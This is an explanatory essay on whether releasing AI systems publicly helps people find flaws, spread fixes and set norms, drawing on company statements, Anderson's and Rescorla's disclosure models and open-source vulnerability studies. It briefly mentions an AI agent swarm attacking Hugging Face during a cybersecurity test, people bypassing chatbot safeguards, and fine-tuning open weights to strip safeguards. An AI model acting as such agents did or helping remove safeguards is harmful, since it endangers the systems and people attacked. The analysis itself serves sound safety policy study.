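# Does public release of AI systems help people find flaws, share fixes and set norms?

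## The claim that public release makes AI safer

Public release of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means making it available to anyone, either as a service on the developer's computers or as files that people download and run themselves. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT as a service, while Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its Llama models as files. Both companies, along with many advocates of open-source software, have argued that wide release makes AI safer as well as more useful. They argue, roughly, that a large and varied public finds flaws that a developer's own testers would miss, that the developer or somebody else fixes them, and that people meanwhile work out how they want one another to use the technology. A flaw here means any property of a system that causes or permits harm, such as bias in its answers or a security hole.

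The idea comes from software. Eric Raymond, a programmer and essayist, wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who published early versions of the Linux operating system often and let strangers send in corrections. Raymond also wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly understand almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. More people are supposed to help because the person who notices a problem may not be the one who sees how to fix it. Researchers have since tested the law on real software. Raymond was writing about source code, though, which a competent stranger can read line by line.

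### What the proponents say

OpenAI's version of the claim is mostly about learning. In a 2023 statement of its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI generally smarter than humans, OpenAI proposed releasing successively more powerful systems so that society and AI could "co-evolve" and people could work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The company calls this policy iterative deployment.

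OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that whether release helps safety depends on how AGI arrives. If it arrives in one jump, developers learn little from today's systems and should handle them more cautiously than their apparent capabilities warrant. OpenAI took that approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. If progress comes in steps, each system is the best available guide to the next, and release helps safety. The argument for release therefore depends on how well lessons from one system apply to its successor. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as useful for later ones but not definitive. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), adds that the company does not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy.

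In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open AI systems should do less accidental harm because outsiders can examine them. He pointed to the security record of open-source software, applying Linus's law to AI almost unchanged. A year later he was more cautious. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, described the shift as a possible sign that Meta would scale back its open releases because of the risks of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability.

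By August 2026 Zuckerberg was again defending open release, but on different grounds. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg*, that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, reports that, in his view, individuals, businesses, governments and rival AI systems act as checks on one another. Howard (2023), an advocate of open-source AI, had made a similar case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He warned that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power, and contrasted "defending society" with "empowering society to defend itself".

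OpenAI's recent statements combine these themes. In June 2026, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in an essay comparing AI with cars that broad access "can itself enhance safety". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from the same month, links safety to a broad distribution of power, on the ground that more of the world could then help build resilience. In September, Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a system can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, so neither earlier statement should be read as a call for release without rules.

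Altman put the matter most bluntly in October 2026. In The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*, he says he would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse if it meant that a single laboratory held the technology and doled out the benefits. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with it. In the same interview, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), he says some bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience". His tolerance does not extend to "the really catastrophic risks", as quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*.

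These statements make different claims. Raymond's law and Zuckerberg's 2024 letter predict that systems open to the public will have fewer uncorrected flaws. Iterative deployment adds the prediction that people will adapt and agree on sensible rules. Altman's bargain is to accept the harms of release for the sake of its benefits, so it could be a good one even if release made AI no safer. Zuckerberg's argument from the balance of power could be right even if no user ever reported a flaw. Evidence about bug reports, patches and rules of use bears on the predictions about flaws and people but can do little to settle the other two arguments.

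### The case for holding back

David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI, has argued strongly for the opposing view. In his three and a half years there, he helped draft the company's framework for judging dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. His essay explaining his resignation argued that AI companies should adopt safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Learning from failures works as long as the harm from each one is tolerable, and he thinks that may soon no longer be the case for AI companies.

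One of his examples fits the argument less well than it seems to. He cites a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) that attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but this happened during a cybersecurity test, not in public use. It is evidence against OpenAI's controls more than against public release. OpenAI told reporters that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also says that it borrows layered defences from aerospace and nuclear power, so he and the company disagree less about whether redundancy is needed than about how much of it a developer should have proved before release.

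A second objection to public release is that attackers may put a new capability to use before defenders do. An AI system that is good at finding security holes helps both groups. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new tools. A hospital, for example, has to buy the system, train its staff and schedule the repairs. One proposal is therefore to give such systems to vetted defenders first, as companies have done with some cybersecurity models. The Knight essay acknowledges the attackers' advantage but favours building up society's resilience over the most restrictive response. Zuckerberg would object to the delay itself. He warns that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead.

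Public release can also expose people to risks they never agreed to take. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam may never have used the product, and gets nothing from what the developer learns from the case. Adam Carlson, a pollster quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Altman asked people to accept bad things without specifying which. The complaint is fair, because accepting embarrassing chatbot replies is quite different from accepting attacks on hospitals.

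Altman's opponents ask for something somewhat different from the alternative he describes, in which a single laboratory decides who gets what. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as wanting safety tests of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". OpenAI acknowledges it may limit some future models to trusted users. Both camps therefore accept some restriction but disagree about where it should begin and who should bear the burden of proof.

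### What outsiders can see, change and repair

"Release" covers arrangements that differ in almost everything that matters for finding and mending flaws.

| Form of access | What outsiders can see | What they can change | Who can repair a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted release: public use through the company's servers | Outputs, and whatever the company publishes | The settings on offer | The company, for all users at once |
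| Open-weight release: anyone may download the trained model | The model's weights, often without its training data | Their own copy, safeguards included | Anyone, but only in their own copy |
| Restricted access: selected and vetted users only | Outputs, and more if the developer agrees | Whatever the agreement allows | The developer, possibly before the public meets the flaw |

Under hosted release, the public can complain about flaws but can't fix them, while the company can monitor how people use the system, change it overnight or withdraw it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes an example of this control. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted its restrictions on a model called Fable 5, and users around the world regained access the next day.

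The analogy with Linux is limited because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can read through a model's weights and pick out the ones behind a bad answer. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion of them and runs on a home computer with no internet connection. Griffin and Wagner note in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that users can download and alter it but do not get everything that went into making it. Outsiders mostly find flaws in an open model by testing it, as they do with a hosted one, but they can test far more because they can probe its internals and retrain it.

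Outsiders can use retraining to repair an open model or to break it. OpenAI says in its safety statement that a developer thinking of publishing weights should consider how a malicious party could modify them, including by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). The developer also receives no report from a copy running offline when something goes wrong.

Open weights have one clear advantage for defenders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. When the company fed its attack logs to closed commercial AI tools, the tools treated the logs as potentially malicious. According to the Indian Express, Hugging Face turned instead to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The open model worked, though a vetted-access scheme with looser filters might have worked as well.

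### From finding a flaw to agreeing on norms

The claim that public release makes AI safer combines five claims: people find flaws, they report them, someone fixes them, the fixes spread, and users come to agree on norms. Each can be true while the next is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that users find 90% of the flaws in a model, report 70% of those they find, and see 80% of the reported flaws fixed. Then about half of all flaws have a fix (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504). If each fix reaches only half of the copies in use, the average copy has fixes for about a quarter of the flaws. A developer who quoted the 90% in good faith could make people seem much safer than they are.

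A large number of flaw reports is weak evidence that public release helps people find flaws, since a badly made product also attracts many reports. Better evidence would be serious flaws that ordinary users found after competent testers, with time and access, had missed them. It would count against the claim if a few paid specialists found nearly every flaw that matters, or if serious flaws went unnoticed for years in publicly released systems. Attackers also find flaws, but their discoveries don't help anyone else until others learn of them.

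Someone who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can tell the developer, post the method for attention, sell it or keep it to themselves. The claim that public release makes AI safer depends on most finders telling the developer, ideally through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. Someone also has to triage the reports, which means checking which are real, new and urgent. If worthless reports arrive faster than people can check them, a larger crowd makes reporting less effective.

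Developers usually fix ordinary software by changing particular lines of code, but to change a model's behaviour they may have to retrain it or put a filter in front of it. Either remedy can stop the reported example while a reworded request still gets through. Evidence of a fix should therefore show that the whole class of failure has disappeared and stays away in later versions, without new failures taking its place. Speed also matters, because a fix that arrives after attackers have begun to use a flaw protects only the people they have not yet reached.

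When a hosted AI system is fixed, nearly all its users get the fix by design. With open weights, the spread of a fix depends on thousands of separate decisions. The claim that public release makes AI safer would gain support if most people running an open model moved to the corrected version within weeks, and lose support if old copies and the altered models built from them stayed in use with the flaw.

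**Agreeing on norms.** A norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to object when someone breaks it. An illustrator follows a norm if she labels a picture as made with AI because her colleagues label theirs and would object if she didn't. If she labels it to avoid a legal fine, she is obeying a law. If the image service adds the label to every file and gives her no choice, the label is company policy. If she adds it without caring whether anyone else does or would object to its absence, she is acting out of habit.

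Companies can easily mistake their own rules for society's norms. OpenAI, for example, publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and invites the public to comment on it. Consulting people about a company's policy doesn't show that they share a norm. Evidence of a norm would be users correcting one another where the company has no say, and behaving differently as a result. Persistent disagreement would count against the claim that release helps set norms, as would good behaviour that stopped when a filter was removed. Agreement alone wouldn't show that release makes AI safer, because people can also settle on a bad norm, such as admiring whoever breaks a safeguard fastest.

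### The comparison problem

A flaw found after public release supports the claim only if narrower testing would have missed it or found it later. Suppose users report 100 flaws in the month after a release, and a few hundred hired testers would have caught 80 of them in the same month. Public release then added 20 discoveries, but during that month anyone could stumble on or exploit all 100 flaws. Every real count of flaws is hard to interpret because nobody can observe what narrower testing would have found.

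The best way to estimate what public release adds is to look at systems that a limited group tested seriously beforehand, and see what the public then found that the group had missed. The kind of flaw also matters. Some failures appear only in a rare language or after weeks of conversation with the same person, and a small team would plausibly never have found them. But a failure that any competent tester could have triggered in an afternoon mostly shows that the developer tested too little.

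GPT-2, OpenAI's founding example, is weak evidence that public release makes AI safer. Altman now calls the company's fears about the model "a misplaced worry" and credits the episode with the discovery of iterative deployment. But if GPT-2 did little damage, the simplest explanation is that it was too weak to do much. Its release is no evidence that the public found and fixed dangers that OpenAI would have missed, and it is a poor guide to what would happen with a system strong enough to break into a company's network.

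Counting incidents by type of access has the same problem. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that the most alarming behaviour so far has come to light at the most safety-conscious institutions. He declines to use this as evidence that wide distribution is safer, and calls that argument dishonest, because only those institutions yet have models above a certain threshold of danger. For now, finding more incidents inside closed laboratories than among users of open models would mainly reflect who owns the strongest systems.

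## What formal models say about openness, attackers and defenders

Researchers can get around the comparison problem by writing down assumptions about how people find and fix flaws, then working out what a smaller group of testers would have found. They have done this for ordinary software since the 1990s and more recently for AI. The software models mostly cover vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use, so they are less useful for studying bias or bad advice.

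### How reliability grows with testing

Large programs improve more slowly under testing than one might expect. If a random test triggers a particular bug with probability Eᵢ, and programmers remove the bug as soon as a test reveals it, the chance that it survives t tests falls exponentially, as about e^(−Eᵢt). But when a researcher named Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s, he found that the failure rate of the whole system fell only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling the testing halved the failure rate.

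Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explained the discrepancy. They assume a program with many bugs, testers who try inputs at random, and programmers who correct every bug that a test reveals without adding new ones. The failure rate after t tests is then the sum, over all the bugs, of the chance that a test triggers the bug multiplied by the chance that the bug is still there:

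E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt)

At any moment the bugs that matter most are those with Eᵢ close to 1/t. Testers have already found most of the easier ones, and the harder ones seldom cause trouble. As testing goes on, a rarer layer of bugs takes over as the main source of failures. Brady and colleagues argue, with mathematics borrowed from thermodynamics, that over a wide range the number of bugs with a trigger rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε. Roughly speaking, there are as many bugs that show up once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as bugs that show up once in 10,000 to 100,000. Adams's data fit this fairly well for the rarer bugs. Writing K for the constant of proportionality and adding up the contributions gives

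E(t) ≈ ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

K depends on the program's initial quality. The formula holds when the number of tests is much larger than the number of bugs but much smaller than the number of possible inputs, as is the case for most real software.

Software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs about 10,000 hours of testing, and usually more. The number of bugs left falls with the logarithm of the testing time t, so each tenfold increase in testing removes about the same number of bugs as the one before. A crowd of testers ten times as large keeps finding bugs, but it doesn't make all of them shallow, as Raymond said enough eyeballs would.

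Another point in the paper is more encouraging for advocates of release. Real testers concentrate on what they know rather than choosing inputs at random, and a program that has come to look reliable to one tester often shows important bugs soon after a second tester takes over. A varied group should therefore find more bugs than one team working the same total number of hours. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined this prediction using data from bug bounties, which are standing offers of payment for valid bug reports.

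The assumption of clean repairs fits ordinary code better than it fits AI, because programmers can rerun old tests on code automatically. If retraining a model fixes only the reported example, or causes a new failure, E(t) falls more slowly than K/t.

### Anderson's symmetry result

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer and one of the paper's three authors, used the law to ask whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he found that it makes no difference in the long run.

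Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested the program for t hours with the source, and attackers have to work without it, attackers find a hole at the rate K/(λt). Secrecy has helped by a factor of λ. But if the defenders also had to work without the source, their t hours were worth only t/λ hours of proper testing. More bugs remain, and someone with the source would now find one at the rate K/(t/λ), or λK/t. Attackers without the source are λ times slower than that, so their rate is

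(1/λ) × (λK/t) = K/t

In Anderson's model, λ is the factor by which hiding the source code slows the search for flaws, and it cancels out when it applies equally to attackers and defenders. With K set to 1 and λ to 4 (Anderson cites an estimate of between 3 and 5 for mature systems), an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a hole after 10,000 hours of testing, whether both sides have the source code or neither does.

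This result covers how easy flaws are to find but not how many people are looking, and public release changes both. More users mean more testing, which lowers K/t, but they may also include more attackers. If hostile and friendly effort both rise tenfold, attackers make ten times as many attempts at a tenth of the success rate, so the number of successful attacks doesn't change. In this idealised setting, release reduces successful attacks only if it increases the number of people who report flaws by a larger factor than the number who exploit them.

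Anderson showed that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions, in which bugs are numerous and independent, people find them at random, and somebody fixes each one immediately. He compared this result with a theorem in auction theory, under which all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue on average in ideal conditions. But governments raised very different sums from their mobile-phone spectrum auctions, because conditions weren't ideal and small differences in the rules mattered. Anderson then described how real software departs from his own ideal conditions.

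| Departure from the ideal | How it works | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | Vendors delay patches and customers delay installing them, so attackers use holes that are already public | Attackers |
| A new type of attack | Anyone can quickly check open code for the weakness; checking closed code takes longer | Closed systems, for a while |
| Cost of repairs | Testers with the source report more bugs, and staff must fix them all to reach the same reliability | Closed systems, on cost |
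| New features | New code brings new bugs, and commercial vendors tend to add more of it than volunteers do | Open systems |
| Related bugs | One discovery leads to others, as happened with the processors that protect cash-machine PINs | Attackers at first; defenders if one remedy covers the whole class |
| Care in writing | Programmers who expect others to read their code may write it better, so K starts lower | Open systems |
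| Quality of testing | Users of open software may report bugs better, but hostile outsiders test harder than paid evaluators | Either |
| Vendors' incentives | Firms ship early to win a market, keep quiet to protect their image or blame a supplier | Attackers, unless the threat of publication forces a fix |
| Uneven attention | Volunteers avoid dull components, which the least experienced programmers may also have written | Attackers |
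| Free-riding | Everyone benefits from other people's testing, so each person does too little | Attackers |

The strength of these effects has to be measured, and Anderson offered only a rough check. In the early 2000s Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. On the K/t law alone, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson guessed that better code or more effective testing made up the difference for Linux. He may be right, but counts of reported vulnerabilities also depend on who looks for them and reports them, so the comparison can't show which effect explains the result.

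Large numbers of rare bugs create a further imbalance, in the attacker's favor. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* gives the extreme example of a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. Together the bugs cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker, who can use any of them, needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours removes only about 1,000 bugs, and has roughly one chance in a thousand of having removed the one the attacker found. Chatbots accept almost any text as input, so they plausibly have a great many rare failures too, and defenders would do better to look for fixes that remove whole classes of them.

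### When finding a flaw protects anyone

The discussion so far has treated removing a bug as a gain, but the security researcher Eric Rescorla pointed out that it also has a downside. When a vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn about the hole and can use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked when the gain outweighs this harm.

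Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first person to discover a vulnerability. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix and attackers exploit the machines still without it, at a total cost of C_pub. If she keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, it costs nothing. But a hostile person may find it independently, with probability pᵣ. He and his associates then exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. At that point the vendor publishes a fix and the public costs follow as before. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

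pᵣ × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

or, rearranged, if pᵣ > C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub). With invented figures of 100 for the public phase and 25 for the secret one, a hostile rediscovery would have to be more than 80% likely. If the secret phase cost 300, a probability above 25% would do. Disclosure therefore looks best for flaws that attackers are likely to find and can exploit badly before anyone notices.

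Rescorla tried to make assumptions that favoured disclosure. For instance, he assumed that every rediscovery is hostile, although a second well-meaning finder would only delay the harm to the public. He still found little evidence that disclosure was worthwhile, because he saw no firm sign in the records he studied that the stock of vulnerabilities was shrinking. If the stock is practically endless, someone else is very unlikely to find the same vulnerability.

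He also considered what happens if hostile finders eventually discover every flaw. The inequality then always holds, but it ignores time, and most people would rather suffer a given loss later than now. Using the fastest depletion his data allowed, an average wait of about four years, and discounting future losses at 3% a year, he calculated that a hostile discovery would have to do about 12% more damage than a friendly one to justify disclosure. At a discount rate of 12%, the figure rises to 52%. He doubted that the difference was even 10%, since secrets among attackers tend to leak within about a month and users are slow to patch. This last step is the weakest, because expert attackers who choose their victims carefully could do a great deal of damage in a month.

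Critics instead disputed Rescorla's estimate of pᵣ. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Simon (2004) replied that in his experience the bugs he found were very much correlated with those others were likely to find. People use similar tools and look in similar places. Rescorla's estimate assumes that every remaining bug is equally likely to be found next, so correlation would make pᵣ larger than he thought. Rescorla (2004) answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that hadn't been studied enough. AI makes the question more pressing, because people who run the same model over the same code may well find the same holes.

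Rescorla notes in a footnote that disclosure does little harm if the vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. This matters more for AI than it did for most software, because a company can often fix a hosted chatbot without giving attackers a patch to study. The harm from disclosure, C_pub, is then close to zero, and even a small chance that attackers would rediscover the flaw justifies reporting it. A developer that publishes corrected weights can't fix a flaw this way, because anyone can compare the new files with the old, and people go on running the old ones.

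### Published AI research

Rescorla assumes that a fix exists. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that many misuses of AI may have no fix. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides appealed to norms from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. One of two master's students who replicated the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison between AI and computer security was sound. They considered only deliberate misuse of published research, including code and trained models, and set aside the other benefits of openness.

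How much attackers gain from a publication depends partly on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common argument for publishing, that another group is about to publish the same result, because every group could say this. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The gain also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. They have to notice and understand it, and have the money, computing power or skill that the publication doesn't supply. Attackers can sometimes use defensive work too, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

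Publication helps people most when they can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps strong teams that were already close to it, ready-made code helps weaker teams, and trained weights help anyone who couldn't afford to train the model.

Defenders, too, benefit only from information that is new to them and that they can use, so a warning about an obvious misuse is worth little. The benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a remedy once they hear of the problem, and on whether a good remedy is possible. It may not be possible if the weakness is built into the system rather than superficial, if defenders can't detect an attack or can't stop one they detect, or if the attack would overwhelm any defence. Somebody also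 has to spread the remedy, which is easier when one company can change a website for all its visitors at once than when thousands of owners must each deal with a faulty door lock.

Most of these points favour disclosing software vulnerabilities. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the hole completely, automatic updates distribute it, and attackers had a fair chance of finding the hole anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness that a researcher published in 2003 in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings. It let someone with one ordinary key work out the master key, and he wrote that the only completely effective remedy was to replace the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of computer security, his own field.

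AI research, they argue, is often closer to the case of locks, because many misuses exploit ordinary social habits that are hard to change. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. No patch can remove that habit, and few people would want to give it up. Warning the public also has a drawback, since people may stop believing true information along with the false.

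Detectors are the usual defense, and releasing a model can help people build them. But attackers can also train against a detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a system that generates fake news for study, found that the articles left after filtering with a detector were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Using even a good detector of fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls. And the defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, whose own AI researchers were the people most likely to have made the discovery without help.

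Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They give examples rather than measurements, so the size of that fraction is unknown. Their argument fits voice fraud, where the weakness lies in society, but hardly fits a hosted chatbot that gives biased answers, because the weakness lies in the product and one company can correct it for everyone. They make a similar distinction in an appendix on unintended harms, where they say the main remedy is to fix the technology itself, possibly before publication. AI that finds holes in ordinary software falls somewhere in between, because the holes can be patched but many organisations have to install the patches.

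### Whom a delay holds back

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two of these factors: whether people would get the capability anyway, and how fast defenders can act. Commey assumes that if a developer withholds an AI model, each group of actors finds an adequate substitute at some constant rate r, by stealing the model, training its own or using a foreign release. The chance that a group still has no substitute after time T is e^(−rT). Releasing the model immediately therefore adds q × e^(−rT) to the group's expected capability at time T, where q is how useful the model is to that group.

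Under Commey's starting values, which he assumed rather than estimated from data, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both, release helps the defenders more, which supports Zuckerberg's complaint about delay. But release also gives nearly the whole capability to a third group, opportunists who would never have found a substitute. Commey concludes that each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, is best for some values of the inputs.

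The model also tests a compromise in which vetted defenders get a system before everyone else. This head start works only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. For example, if deployment takes three months on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's starting rate, a three-month head start works 57% of the time and a six-month one 74%. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which treats the same period as a game between an attacker and a defender, adds that a company may choose a shorter head start than would be best for defenders because it bears the cost of delay itself. No public data exist on those costs, so the paper uses a range of assumed values.

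### Two illustrations: triage and a race

Anderson's idealised model assumed that somebody fixed each bug as soon as it was found. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, instead limits how many flaws an organisation can handle each month. The backlog changes each month by the number of reports that arrive minus the number that staff clear, and it stays under control only if, on average, fewer reports arrive than staff can handle.

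Suppose a triage team can check 15 reports a month. While it receives 10 a month, it keeps up. If the number rises to 60, the backlog grows by 45 a month and reaches 270 after six months. A report that joins the end of the queue at that point will wait a year and a half. Even if reports then fall back to 10 a month, the team can check only five old reports a month, so it needs 54 months to clear the backlog.

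Whether users are worse off depends on what the extra reports contain. If all 60 describe real flaws, the team confirms 15 a month instead of 10, so users are better off despite the queue. If the extra 50 are worthless and the team takes reports as they come, it reaches only a quarter of the 10 real ones, or 2.5 a month. Good sorting would prevent this, but Faghani assumes that sorting gets worse as a team becomes overloaded, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. He is guessing how quickly it gets worse.

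He also simulated a network of 260 connected systems. When flaws were discovered at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity reduced his measure of risk to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% left it at 0.83. These figures don't support his abstract's suggestion that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks of this kind. The simulation does support the simpler point that an organisation should add repair capacity when it adds ways of finding flaws.

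In a hypothetical race between attackers and defenders, someone privately reports a flaw on day 0, and the developer publishes it with a fix on day 45. Every 30 days after that, half of the users who are still unprotected install the fix. If an attack begins on day 50, 89% of users are exposed, compared with 45% if it begins on day 80. With a million users, that is a difference of about 445,000 people.

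The developer could cut the share of users exposed on day 50 from 89% to 71% either by publishing the fix ten days earlier or by getting users to update three times as fast. With a hosted system, nearly all users get the fix on day 45, so neither attack affects many users. But if the attack begins on day 40, all users are exposed under either form of release, and only a faster fix or a temporary shutdown would have helped.

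AI may speed up both attackers and defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a case in which AI quadruples the rates at which vulnerabilities appear, attackers exploit them and defenders close them. The number of open vulnerabilities settles at the same level as before. This result is close to Anderson's symmetry, with speed in place of openness, and it fails for the same reason if one side speeds up more than the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers it uncertain which side AI helps more, but notes that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and have no standard way to check the quality of AI ones, while attackers can use whatever works.

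Speeding up only one part of defenders' work is also not enough. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of active attackers can grow, and that growth has to stay slower than both the discovery and the patching of holes. In the paper's numerical example, AI makes patching faster but leaves discovery as the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits becomes unlimited. This is the reverse of the triage example, where discovery was plentiful and people were short of time.

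### What has to be measured

Rediscovery happens when a second party independently finds the same flaw, and Rescorla's inequality depends on how often that party is hostile. Data on this will always be incomplete, because a company that pays for reports can count duplicates, but attackers don't report the flaws they find. Triage capacity, the number of reports a team can check in a month, is easier to measure, but it means little without the number of reports arriving and the share that are real.

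Time to fix runs from the first report of a flaw to a working remedy. For an AI model, a working remedy must also stop reworded requests. Time to exploit runs from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack. In the race above, time to exploit is five days in one case and 35 in the other. It is negative if attackers strike before disclosure. Because it is based only on known attacks, it can overstate how much time defenders had.

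Uptake is the share of users or copies that receive the fix. It should be reported at a stated time, because the risk is very different if half of users have the fix after a month than if half have it after a year. With open weights, a developer can count downloads of the corrected version but not the old copies still running.

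## What studies of open-source software found

Researchers have tested Linus's law most thoroughly on open-source software, because its projects keep public records of who changed each file and when each vulnerability was fixed. The records contain much less about people who read the code and found nothing, so researchers have estimated the number of reviewers indirectly, most often by counting the people who edited a file. This measure is imperfect because people who edit a file can add vulnerabilities to it, which people who only read it can't do.

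### People who edit code

*Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) examined whether a project could have so many developers that its security suffered. It studied the kernel, or core, of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercially supported version of Linux. Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) updated the kernel data and added the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark.

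For the kernel, he took the 10,454 files that developers had changed in the 16 months before release. He labelled a file vulnerable if it later needed a patch for a security hole reported by February 2010. An average of 5.0 developers had changed each of the 284 vulnerable files, compared with 2.2 for the other files. Of the files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But those files made up less than a tenth of all the vulnerable files.

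The pattern held in PHP and Wireshark. In all three projects, files that at least six developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability, according to the abstracts on the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* page.

Meneely also drew a network that linked two developers if they had changed the same file within a month of each other, and looked for files that connected otherwise separate groups. He counted the shortest paths through the network that ran along such a link. The count averaged 124.2 for vulnerable kernel files and 18.4 for the others. He took this as support for Linus's law, since groups that share a file but otherwise don't work together can't pool what they know. The result for the number of editors counted against the law, and he took it as evidence of "too many cooks in the kitchen".

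Neither result shows that extra people caused the vulnerabilities. Vulnerable kernel files had also gone through more recorded changes, 14.2 on average compared with 4.0 for the others, and frequent changes create more chances for mistakes no matter who makes them. A statistical model that combined Meneely's four measures of developer activity found only about 40% of the vulnerable files, averaged over the three projects. More than four-fifths of the files it flagged had no known vulnerability.

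Two later studies by Meneely and colleagues suggest that developers' inexperience matters more than their number. In one, the researchers traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that had introduced them, and found that a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if the developer was new to that code. In the other, a five-year study of a Cisco networking product, larger teams and steady growth were associated with better quality later on, and accelerating growth with worse quality. According to RIT's abstracts, these findings are correlations too, but they are consistent with newcomers making mistakes until somebody teaches them the code.

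### People who review it

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, offers a more direct test because its developers review one another's changes. Meneely and seven colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 of these reviews, 185,948 recorded changes and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers adjusted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

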